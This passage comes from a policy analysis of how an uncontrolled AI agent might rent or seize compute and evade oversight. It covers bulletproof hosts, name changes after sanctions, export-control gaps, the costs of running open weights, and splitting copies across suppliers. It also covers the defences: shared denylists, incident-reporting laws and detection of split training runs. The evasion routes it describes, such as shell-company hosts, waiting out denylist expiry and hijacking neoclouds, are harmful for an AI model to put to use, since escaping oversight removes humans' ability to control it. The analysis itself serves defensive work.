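This service was also cheap. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it did not, although servers for the riskiest uses cost about 3.5 times as much as those that allowed none. Only about a fifth of the abuse-tolerant offers ever found a buyer, so MaxiDed had more servers on offer than customers for them. For every type of abuse, hosting companies cut off at most 23% of the servers before the lease ended. Customers with the riskiest uses took short leases, and those who lost a server lost a median of six days' use.

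Over the whole period, MaxiDed made only about $280,000 in profit on revenue of $3.4 million, before deducting staff and office costs. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small rise in costs might make a business like this unsustainable. I am less optimistic about that because MaxiDed was not its owners' only business.

They also ran a file-sharing service that made more than $4 million and used MaxiDed's servers for free, so they could afford to run a hosting company that lost money.

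### Sanctions and a change of name

The United States and its allies have since tried to raise these costs through sanctions, which freeze a firm's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian host Zservers in early 2025 and another, Aeza, nearly five months later, according to The Hacker News (2025). On 20 July, within three weeks of the Aeza sanctions, the security firm Silent Push saw blocks of Aeza's internet addresses start to move to a network run by the company Hypercore.

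Hypercore was a British company. According to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025), Britain sanctioned Aeza only in November, on the same day that Britain and the United States sanctioned Hypercore as Aeza's front company. For about four months before that, Aeza was under sanctions in the United States but not in Britain, where it had a company. This gap arose even though neither country is permissive in the usual sense and the two cooperate closely.

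The Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that the November announcement also covered Media Land, a third Russian host, along with three of its leaders and three affiliated businesses. Britain's National Crime Agency (2025) said the measures would make it harder for criminals to plan, launch and profit from their schemes. That may be true of criminals who need a host with a stable name, but Aeza's move suggests that a host can change its name much faster than governments can add the new one to a sanctions list.

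In 2026 the authorities acted in a different order against First VPN Service, which helped ransomware gangs hide their origins. European police took down its infrastructure in May, and the United States sanctioned it in July, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). This order probably works better, because a firm that has already lost its machines gains less from changing its name.

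Some hosts sell customers a change of name. In March 2026 Virtualine, whose website American authorities seized in October, advertised an "additional protection plan". According to the US Department of Justice, if police made an official request about a customer on the plan, Virtualine would move that customer's operation to an unaffiliated shell company and switch the server back on. An AI using such a host could have its account replaced without doing anything itself.

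### Restricted chips through an American cloud

Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* reports that Shenzhen University paid $27,996 for an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. The university did not need a lax host to get this access, because it bought the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology.

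This broke no American rule. The rules covered exports of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents time on a chip in a data centre does not export it. Because the gap was in American law itself, Amazon would have had no violation to report even if it had known who was behind Yunda.

Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Some wanted far more than Shenzhen University did. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked for 500 servers with eight A100 chips each, 4,000 chips in total. A computing centre in Hefei won the contract, but Reuters could not find out whose cloud the centre used.

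The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule narrows this gap for companies with Chinese parents, more than two years after the Reuters story. But it applies only to "significant" computing, and a $28,000 account might not count. Export controls also don't keep all restricted chips out of China. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists restricted hardware that still appeared in Chinese procurement records between July 2025 and January 2026, including a contract for four A100s.

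### What it takes to run a strong model

MaxiDed's customers could do a lot of harm with a $146 server. An AI could use such a server to run software and send requests to a model hosted elsewhere, but not to run a strong model.

An AI avoiding the companies that host models would need a model's weights (its parameters) and enough chips to run them. If it could not take its own weights, it could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One of the strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot released its weights in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

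Its predecessor, K3, is the same size. In July the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100 chips for $64 an hour. The weights alone took up about 1,561 gigabytes, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The official minimum is a single server with eight of Nvidia's much newer B300 chips, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving many users, according to GMI Cloud.

At $64 an hour, the 32 chips cost about $1,540 a day. The very active agent that Bollinger and colleagues describe would spend $75 a day on output from a hosted model, so running its own model would cost about 20 times as much. The agent would have to pay roughly the difference to avoid the "inference chokepoint", where Bollinger and colleagues think defenders have the best chance of seeing it.

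Several agents could share that cost, because one set of weights can serve many conversations at once. SemiAnalysis measured an older Kimi model on H200 chips with about 6 to 17 simultaneous users, depending on how quickly each user got an answer. If 32 H100s could serve 20 agents, each agent's share would be about $77 a day, close to the price of a hosted model. An agent that earned more than about $540 a week could then pay for its own computing.

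Training a new model takes far more. An H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Heim and Egan supported for identity checks, would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. The table compares the three uses at Hyperstack's price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Use | H100 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
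| Up to 20 copies | 32 | $560,000 a year |
| 1,000 copies | 1,600 | $28 million a year |
| Training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | About 29,000 | $139 million |

MaxiDed's revenue averaged less than $500,000 a year, too little to rent 32 H100s year-round. Shenzhen University's $28,000 would have rented them for 18 days.

### Who has the chips

Most AI chips belong to a few American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. The total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. That leaves over four million with everyone else. Running 20 copies would take fewer than one in 100,000 of those, running 1,000 copies about one in 2,700, and the training run about one in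 150. (These comparisons are rough, because H100-equivalents measure a chip's speed and not its memory.)

The four million figure does not measure the capacity of permissive countries. It includes AI developers that use their own chips, large cloud companies and Chinese firms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not where they are, and American companies often build data centres abroad. *AI Chip Owners* also assumes that most Chinese-owned chips are in China, and it leaves out smuggled chips. It groups the owners of a significant minority of the world's capacity as "Other", and a small, careless rental company would be in that group.

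Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2026) counts more than 100 providers of computing for generative AI, including new specialised firms, often called neoclouds. But these providers have little spare capacity. Contrary Research cites anecdotal reports from brokers that demand exceeds supply by 50 to one, and reports that rental prices for the H100, a four-year-old chip, began to rise in 2026. With so many buyers, a provider can turn away one that seems strange without losing revenue, though it might instead accept whoever pays first.

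Peer-to-peer markets, where people rent out their own graphics cards, would add very little capacity for a model of this size. An AI would need about 49 cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each just to hold K3's weights, and home internet connections are much too slow for the cards to work as one machine. Smaller models fit on far less hardware, so an AI that accepted a weaker model would have many more places to run it.

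An AI might also break into a provider's systems instead of renting capacity. MindStudio reports that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that the next AI agents to go rogue successfully will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, because these firms have limited cybersecurity. A break-in would avoid both the price and the customer checks. It would also take chips from paying customers in a very tight market, and they would probably complain quickly.

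Lax suppliers can probably provide enough chips to run a few copies, but probably not enough for training. A single mid-sized company could supply 32 chips without finding the order unusual, and it wouldn't need to be in a permissive country. The 29,000 chips needed for training have to work closely together, and few owners have that many. The run would still be small compared with the computing capacity of the leading developers, each of which uses roughly a million H100-equivalents or more, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

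A thousand copies are a harder case because they don't have to be in one place. An AI could in principle split them across 50 suppliers, using 32 chips at each, so that no supplier would see an especially large customer. The AI would need $28 million a year and 50 suppliers with chips to spare. Few of those suppliers would be lax, so it would also have to deal with careful companies, whose shared reports could then reach the lax ones.

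### What strict countries can do about lax ones

Controlling the supply of chips works best against large concentrations. The United States can make it hard for a country to assemble 29,000 advanced chips, but the Chinese procurement records suggest that it cannot keep out four chips, and probably cannot keep out 32. It also cannot take back chips already delivered, and Chinese companies can increasingly use Huawei's chips instead.

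Cutting off a host's network connections used to work well. According to Noroozian and colleagues, defenders disrupted earlier bulletproof hosts mainly by pressing their suppliers to drop them. MaxiDed had too many suppliers for this to be effective. Although 15 of them provided half of the abuse-tolerant servers it sold, merchants could have replaced those 15 with many others. A reseller of AI chips would have far fewer suppliers to choose from.

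Payment companies can also refuse a host's business. MaxiDed found PayPal harder to use from 2015 and dropped it in early 2018, by which time it was adding new cryptocurrencies. Analysts can still trace cryptocurrency payments. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that the firm TRM Labs linked nearly 44% of the direct payments Virtualine received in 2026 to a Russian drug marketplace. If investigators knew one of an AI's wallets, they might find its hosts by tracing payments from that wallet.

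American sanctions can reach a person almost anywhere. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost her Amazon account, credit card and Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned her in 2025 (Whittaker, 2026, *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions to silence*). An AI that depended on American companies would lose a great deal if the United States sanctioned the right person or company. But defenders would first have to know whom to sanction, so sanctions are mostly useful after a general alarm. A government that sees the United States sanction judges may also be slower to believe an American warning about an AI.

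### Whether a lax state would shelter an AI

A government that tolerates criminals might not tolerate an AI that nobody controls. Criminals can pay bribes, avoid local victims and do the state favours, and the state can arrest them if they stop. It has no such leverage over an AI, which might attack local banks or the government itself.

Even very lax suppliers have limits, which seem to follow local interests. One of MaxiDed's offers, for a server in Saudi Arabia, allowed a spamming tool but not "anti-government sites". Virtualine said customers could use its servers for anything illegal except "child contents and terrorism activities", but it went on hosting images of child abuse, so it evidently did little to enforce its stated limits on paying customers.

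The objection is strongest once the government knows it is dealing with an AI. Before that, the AI looks like any other foreign customer of a local hosting company. A complaint about it may mention only a stolen card, and a state that ignores complaints about such customers will probably ignore this one too.

A government that found out might also prefer to study or use the AI instead of shutting it down, especially if a rival country had built it. That would be dangerous, but the AI would no longer be hidden, and it would depend on a single state that watched it much more closely than its several suppliers had.

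## Shared denylists and incident reports

In the earlier example, an agent lost its account at one cloud company on Monday and opened another elsewhere on Tuesday, because the second company could check only its own records. The first company could have added the customer's details to a shared denylist, a list of identifiers tied to past abuse that several providers contribute to and check customers against. It could also have described the customer's methods in a feed of attack patterns, without naming anyone, or reported the incident to a regulator.

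Only the denylist could have stopped the agent from opening Tuesday's account, and only if the agent reused something on the list. A feed of attack patterns works later and less reliably, but it might help the second company notice after a few days that its new customer behaves like the first company's old one, even if the agent has changed all its identifying details. A report to a regulator helps with Tuesday's account only if the regulator warns the second company.

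People often confuse information sharing with incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety nonprofit that leading AI developers founded in 2023, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that schemes that make this mistake end up poorly suited to their purpose.

### How an entry gets onto a list, and off it

Lantern is a well-documented denylist that technology companies have used since 2023 to warn one another about the sexual exploitation of children. The Tech Coalition, the industry group that runs it, sets out the rules in its *Lantern transparency report 2025*. A denylist for cloud and AI companies could work in much the same way.

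A member that finds abuse on its own service submits an entry, which Lantern calls a signal. The signal may be a web address, a digital fingerprint of an image, a keyword or a piece of account information. The cloud company that caught the agent on Monday would want to list anything the agent might reuse with its next supplier, such as a company name or a device identifier. It would have to leave out the name on the stolen card, because listing it could shut the victim out of other services.

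Lantern's members must review each case by hand before uploading anything. The conduct must break the member's rules against child exploitation, and sharing must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Each signal also needs at least one tag from an agreed vocabulary, so the recipient has some idea of what the sender found.

The choice of tags would matter a lot for an AI denylist. Monday's company knows only that a customer paid with a stolen card, so a list limited to confirmed AI agents would probably be almost empty. A useful list would have to include customers tagged for ordinary payment fraud or false identities, and most of them would be human.

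The next step is to compare the list with each member's customers. If every member can read the list, they all learn who the suspects are. A common improvement is to pass each identifier through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed-length string that nobody can directly turn back. Two companies that hold the same identifier get the same string, so they can compare strings instead. Hashing protects short identifiers badly, because someone can hash every possible identifier and see which ones are on the list. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, and a good graphics card can hash them all in under a minute.

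A cryptographic method called private set intersection protects privacy better than hashing. It lets two companies find the entries they have in common while learning almost nothing else about each other's customers. But it takes more computing, and in its basic form it also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a company name with one letter changed. Lantern relies heavily on restricting access to approved members who have signed a legal agreement.

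In Lantern, a match cannot by itself close an account. The recipient has to investigate and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. This stops one company's mistake from spreading automatically to the others, but it is slow. At the end of 2025, only five of the 31 members had connected their own software to the database, while 22 relied on its user interface. An agent that can open an account in minutes could do a lot before anyone investigated. A cloud company could compromise by letting a match automatically delay a new account or limit its spending until an employee had checked it. An honest customer who was wrongly matched would then be delayed but would not lose the account.

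Lantern expects its members to assess appeals carefully, but only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. If a shared denylist had a similar rule, a customer who convinced one company of her innocence might have to convince the next one too, until the company that listed her withdrew the entry. A central appeals office that could suspend an entry for all members would spare her these repeated appeals.

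Entries also need to expire. Lantern's members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information, partly to follow a retention schedule. Different identifiers would need different lifetimes, because a network address may belong to somebody else within weeks, whereas a company keeps its registration number for as long as it exists. Short lifetimes mean fewer false matches, but an AI could wait for its entry to expire.

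### What Lantern and the banks achieve

Lantern's members shared 983,602 signals in 2025. About 96% were web addresses and content fingerprints. Only 6,941 were pieces of account information, which another provider would most need to recognise a customer. Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts because of the signals, in addition to whatever the senders had already done. Members don't have to report results, so the real figure may be higher.

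Some of this action targeted replacement accounts. Roblox used details from Meta to find other accounts linked to a user it had already banned. In another case, Meta's signals led the payment company Block to 18 accounts whose transactions would have been hard to recognise as suspicious on their own. Links between technology and payment companies would be valuable against an AI that needs the services of both. But the yield was modest. The Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* reports that technology companies shared 1,935 signals in a pilot with payment firms, which opened 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals.

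American banks have a much larger arrangement. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they share information to identify possible money laundering or terrorist activity, according to *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. Registered institutions may share however they like, but they may not share the suspicious activity reports they send to the government, according to Sidley's *Beyond AML*. The law does not set up a central list.

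In June 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury confirmed that banks may also share information about suspected fraud, including IP addresses and groups of accounts with similar identifying details. A bank can warn another bank that has never dealt with the customer, and the second bank can use the warning to decide whether to open an account (McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*). Tuesday's cloud company needed that kind of warning. The legal protection may be weaker than it looks, though. A former bank regulator quoted in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* pointed out that the statute covers money laundering and not fraud, and that no court has tested it.

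FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 7,200 registered institutions, of which about 1,690 mentioned section 314(b) in a suspicious activity report that year. They did so in about 65,480 reports, or 1.4% of the 4.8 million FinCEN received. Banks may share more often than they mention it, but sharing is a small part of how they deal with suspicious customers.

A companion rule, section 314(a), lets police forces and other agencies ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to nearly 14,000 financial institutions, which check it against their records. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN sent 6,883 names and got 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per name. So once an agency knows whom to look for, it can find accounts at many banks with one request. Cloud and AI companies seem to have no equivalent system.

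Warnings cross borders much less often. FinCEN made 359 unprompted disclosures to its foreign counterparts that year and received 888. But international cooperation can work quickly when someone asks for it. Through FinCEN's programme for recovering stolen money that has moved abroad, its partners froze half of the $363 million that victims reported to it in fiscal 2025. In these cases, a victim had noticed the theft and knew where the money had gone, whereas there would be no such victim if an AI had earned its money.

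### The AI developers' own agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws such as jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously.

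Members of the agreement mainly share attack patterns. The category of threats can also include information about particular actors, and members may use what they receive to build profiles of them. But the agreement covers attacks on AI models. An AI that rented ordinary servers from Amazon under a false name would not obviously be attacking a model, so it isn't clear that Amazon could warn Microsoft about it under the agreement.

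It is also hard to tell how much the members share. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them protect their models, but it gives no figures for the amount shared. The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers.

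In April 2026 the agreement moved closer to a denylist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information about distillation campaigns, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Sharing evidence could help one company recognise operators that another had identified, but it did not prevent Alibaba's later and much larger campaign.

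| Scheme | Members | Subject | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 31 technology and payment companies | Child sexual exploitation | Action against 31,504 accounts in 2025 |
| Section 314(b) | More than 7,200 American financial institutions | Money laundering, terrorism and, since June 2026, suspected fraud more explicitly | Mentions in about 65,480 reports in fiscal 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | No figures |

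None of these schemes would connect the three companies in the original example. The banks' protection does not extend to cloud companies, and Lantern covers only one kind of crime. The Forum's members include three of the largest cloud companies, so it might achieve high coverage (the share of relevant supply held by participating providers) if the members widened their agreement to include their cloud customers. But the small hosting and chip-rental companies that an AI might prefer are not members, and the Forum intends to approach other AI developers first.

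### Who reads an incident report

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents. In the European Union, the duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the legal text, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives some of the deadlines in the code that developers can follow to comply. California's requirement is in SB 53 (Counsel Stack reproduces the reporting section), and New York's is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

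| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for a report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
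| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

(The European dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Both American laws also require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.)

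The American laws provide no way for these reports to reach rival companies. California may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York may pass one to other government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Each will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary every year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. According to CalMatters (2025), California's summary may give a clearer idea of how far models can act without human direction. But it could not help a cloud company recognise a customer, and it might arrive a year late. By comparison, Anthropic took three days to find its own incidents after OpenAI's public announcement in July 2026.

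In Europe, too, developers must report to the authorities. A regulator could presumably contact other companies in an emergency, but only if someone thought to do it. New York's new office may have a better option. It can write rules that require more reporting or publication, including information about what happened after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

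Many cases of early accumulation would not produce a report. New York's law counts four things as critical safety incidents. Three require that harm has already occurred, such as a death after a developer loses control of its model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI that was quietly renting servers might meet that definition, if its developer noticed. But only developers have to report under this law, so a cloud company or bank that saw the AI's accounts would not.

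Legislators could widen the definition, but the Frontier Model Forum argues that very broad duties would make important reports hard to find among trivial ones. It thinks near-misses belong in voluntary sharing schemes, and that companies will share less if joining one can trigger a duty to report. The Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in narrow duties. But its point about volume is plausible, because American financial institutions send FinCEN 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year.

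### Why companies hold back

Competitors that exchange information about their customers risk breaking competition law. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), American authorities said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break it, but they made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. This has left AI companies cautious. In June the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law (Meserole, *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). In July 2025 the US government proposed a centre where AI companies could share information about threats, but by February 2026 it had no timetable for setting one up.

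Competition law looks like a manageable problem. A denylist entry needs an identifier and a reason, but not what the customer paid. The scheme also looks less like a joint boycott if each company decides for itself what to do about a match, as Lantern's members do. Congress could give AI companies explicit legal protection, and FDD suggests doing this by amending a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.

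Privacy law is harder to satisfy. An AI may have no right to privacy, but the provider doesn't know that its customer is an AI, and the director of a shell company is a person with rights. Lantern's rules on necessity and retention are meant to deal with this. According to BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, members also promise to accept no entries directly from governments and to challenge government attempts to access the database. This keeps the list from becoming a tool of state surveillance. If an AI denylist had the same ban on government entries, it couldn't accept direct warnings from the police or from a body like AISI, which in July 2026 knew more about its agents' accounts than GitHub did.

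Companies also fear embarrassment. A cloud company loses very little by listing a customer who paid with a stolen card, but a developer that warns others about its own escaped model admits a much more serious failure. So the company with the most useful warning may have the strongest reason to delay it. Google knew about its model's break-ins for over a month before it told the public. A scheme could hide the sender's name from other members, but this would help less with an escaped model than with ordinary fraud, because so few developers could have built the model.

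Some members contribute less than they receive. Only 15 of Lantern's 31 members shared any signals in 2025, up from eight the year before. A scheme could expel members that contribute nothing, but that would be a mistake if it drove out careless providers. They have few discoveries to share, but they are the providers an AI would most like to use, and a warning from another member may be the only thing that prompts them to investigate. The scheme would do better to expel members that ignore their matches.

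False matches could make a denylist unusable. Suppose that a provider has a million customers, ten of them accounts run by an AI. The list correctly matches 90% of the AI's accounts and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else's. The provider gets nine correct matches and about 1,000 wrong ones, so fewer than one match in 100 is right. If it acts only when two separate identifiers match, and errors in the two are independent, it gets about eight correct matches and one wrong one:

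10 × 0.9² ≈ 8 and 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1

Errors are rarely independent, since people who share an office may share both an address and a network. A two-identifier rule would also miss an AI that carried only one old identifier to its new account. Still, the calculation suggests that one match should lead to a closer look and that closing an account should require more. BSR warned that legal pressure could instead push companies to act automatically on every signal they receive.

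Entries can also be deliberately false. A dishonest member could list a rival's customers, or an outsider could deceive an honest member with fabricated complaints. Lantern reduces this risk by vetting applicants and requiring members to review each case themselves. A scheme could also track how often each member's entries turn out to be right, or wait for a second member to confirm an entry before it has any automatic effect. But waiting delays protection. In the Monday example, the second confirmation could come only after Tuesday's company had also let the agent in and caught it.

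### Training runs split between providers

Providers could also compare the work that customers run on their machines. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to catch someone who splits a large training run into parts that are each too small to report. They call this splitting "compute structuring", after the structuring of bank payments.

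The analysis assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model. It also assumes that these providers verify who their customers are, record basic measurements of each job without reading the customer's data, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Finally, it assumes that the customer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer would be out of date.

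The method first sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second and the speed at which the machines exchange data. A job that exceeds set thresholds on all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The method ignores the rest. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of about 10²⁴ total operations at this stage, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that a 2023 American order used for reporting, so that the method also catches the parts of a divided run. A customer could add pointless activity to disguise a job, but that cannot reduce the computing that training needs.

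The method then takes all of one customer's suspicious jobs and adds them up. It includes jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If job *i* used *c_i* operations and the jobs together took time *t*, an inspector should take a look when

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≥ C or (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k)/t ≥ R

where *C* is the legal threshold for the total and *R* is a threshold for speed. Four jobs of 3 × 10²⁵ operations at four providers would each fall below 10²⁶, but their total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would not. The speed threshold is low enough that anyone who stayed under it would need three years or more to train a frontier model.

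Seferis and Fist base their case for the method on its assumptions and did not test it on real workloads. They say it could fail if training were spread over distant machines that hardly communicate. Experiments had already reduced this communication about 500-fold, but only for small models on a few dozen chips. The thresholds would also need regular revision. Estimates they cite suggest that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run of about 10²⁵ operations in two years could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

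The method is meant for training, so it would probably miss an AI that only ran more copies of itself. The 1,600 H100 chips needed for 1,000 copies would perform at most about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, a fifth of the legal threshold. They would also stay below the speed threshold, which is roughly 2,600 such chips if *R* corresponds to three years of training. Many more than ten providers could supply some of those chips.

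Even for training, the method has to group related jobs, and it starts from the customer's identity. If an AI rented through several companies with different directors, the method would add up each company's jobs separately, and every total might look harmless. Identity checks would not help if each director was real and answered truthfully.

Data transfers between the jobs might reveal the connection. Parts of one training run have to exchange updates, or pass a partly trained model from one job to the next. Seferis and Fist point out that a training job normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so one that does is already suspicious. If providers compared records of these transfers, they might find that two customers with different names and owners were training the same model. Separate copies of an AI would have much less need to exchange data, so providers might find nothing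 to connect them.

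## What sharing achieved against phishing and tax evasion

Nobody has measured how much shared reporting would hinder an AI. The closest measurements come from two older problems, phishing and offshore tax evasion. The companies that fought phishing mostly didn't share what they knew, and researchers estimated the effect of not sharing. Tax authorities shared a little at first and a lot later, which allows a comparison of the two periods.

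### Phishing sites that the wrong company knew about

A phishing site imitates a bank's website so that customers will type in their passwords. It keeps collecting passwords until a hosting company removes it, and many banks hire a "takedown" company to arrange the removal. In 2008 each takedown company kept its list of phishing sites from its competitors. If company A found a site imitating a bank that had hired company B, A had no contract to remove it, and B might not know the site existed.

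For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) combined six months of phishing site lists from several sources, including two competing takedown companies, and monitored every site until it disappeared. According to their summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a site lasted about five days longer if the responsible takedown company never learned of it, and about two days longer if the company learned of it late. They weren't sure why the sites unknown to the company came down at all, but their best guess was that somebody else had complained directly to the internet provider.

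*Co-operating to tackle “phishing”* (Clayton and Moore, 2008), a set of slides that Clayton presented that September, shows a sharper contrast. On free hosting services, phishing sites that the imitated brand's owner knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, while those it didn't know about lasted 115 hours. But half of the unknown sites were gone within 29 hours, so a minority of very long-lived sites accounts for much of the difference.

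The slides also estimate the total exposure over six months for the two takedown companies' banks:

| Banks protected by | Hours that sites were online | Hours if the companies had shared | Money at risk | Money at risk with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1,005,000 | 418,000 | $276 million | $113 million |
| Company B | 78,000 | 61,000 | $32 million | $28.5 million |

Sharing would have cut phishing sites' total time online by about 56%. Moore and Clayton's final estimate was that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They call the model behind the dollar figures "rough and ready", so the estimates of time online are probably more reliable. The $326 million also covers only two companies' lists, and several other companies were in the same business.

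These are estimates of what sharing would have done, because the two companies never tried it. They depend on the assumption that a company would have removed the unknown sites about as quickly as the ones it knew about. That may be too optimistic if the sites that were hard to find were also hard to remove. Some criminals had already made removal harder by spreading a site across many hijacked computers, and a shared list would not have made those sites easier to remove. They lasted 96 hours on average, about twice as long as ordinary ones.

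### Why the companies kept their lists

Company A's banks had far more to gain from sharing than company B's because they were bigger, and companies missed a larger share of the sites targeting bigger banks. B also seemed to have the better list, so sharing would mostly have helped its competitor. According to Moran and Moore, most takedown companies saw their lists as a key competitive advantage.

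Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown company Cyveillance, argued that forced sharing would make protection worse. Finding phishing sites takes expensive technology and staff, and he expected the best companies to leave the business if they had to give the results to weaker rivals. Somebody from another company, PhishLabs, pointed out that takedown companies often got their data from internet providers under contracts that prohibited them from passing it on.

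In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, Moore and Clayton replied with a proposal. Companies would send their whole lists of phishing sites, unchecked, to a trusted third party, which would record who sent what and when, and give every member the combined list at once. Each member would pick out the sites that imitated its own clients. An auditor would work out who had helped whom. If A found 200 sites that B had missed, and B found 100 that A had missed, B would pay A an agreed fee for the difference of 100. The organiser could plant a few fake entries to catch members who copied entries and claimed to have found them independently.

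Takedown companies at the conference where the researchers presented their study agreed that sharing would speed up removal, but wanted to be paid for it. In April 2009 the companies were still refusing to share, according to Threatpost, and Moore said much the same later that year in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*. That changed when a group called Avalanche became a serious problem, and security companies and the firms it imitated met in Seattle and began to share data they had kept private. A researcher involved said this helped them take down fake sites much faster, according to Computerwoche's *Report blames 'Avalanche' group for most phishing*, though this is a participant's impression and not a measurement.

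The fee deals well with the problem Olson raised, but it would work less well for a denylist of cloud customers meant to stop an AI, because careless providers would owe the most and could avoid paying by not joining. It might be better to let them join for free and have the large cloud companies or governments pay.

### Treaties that moved the money

For a long time, rich people could hide money from their country's tax authority by putting it in a foreign bank that would not report it. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year, although almost a third were with other havens.

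The treaties were weak because a tax authority could ask about a particular person only if it already had good reason to suspect them. Between 2006 and 2010, the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 such treaties, while one Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested what the treaties did to deposits. They had confidential quarterly figures from the end of 2003 to mid-2011 for 13 havens, showing for instance how much French residents held in Switzerland. Their basic equation is

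log(D_ijq) = α + β × S_ijq + γ_ij + θ_q + ε_ijq

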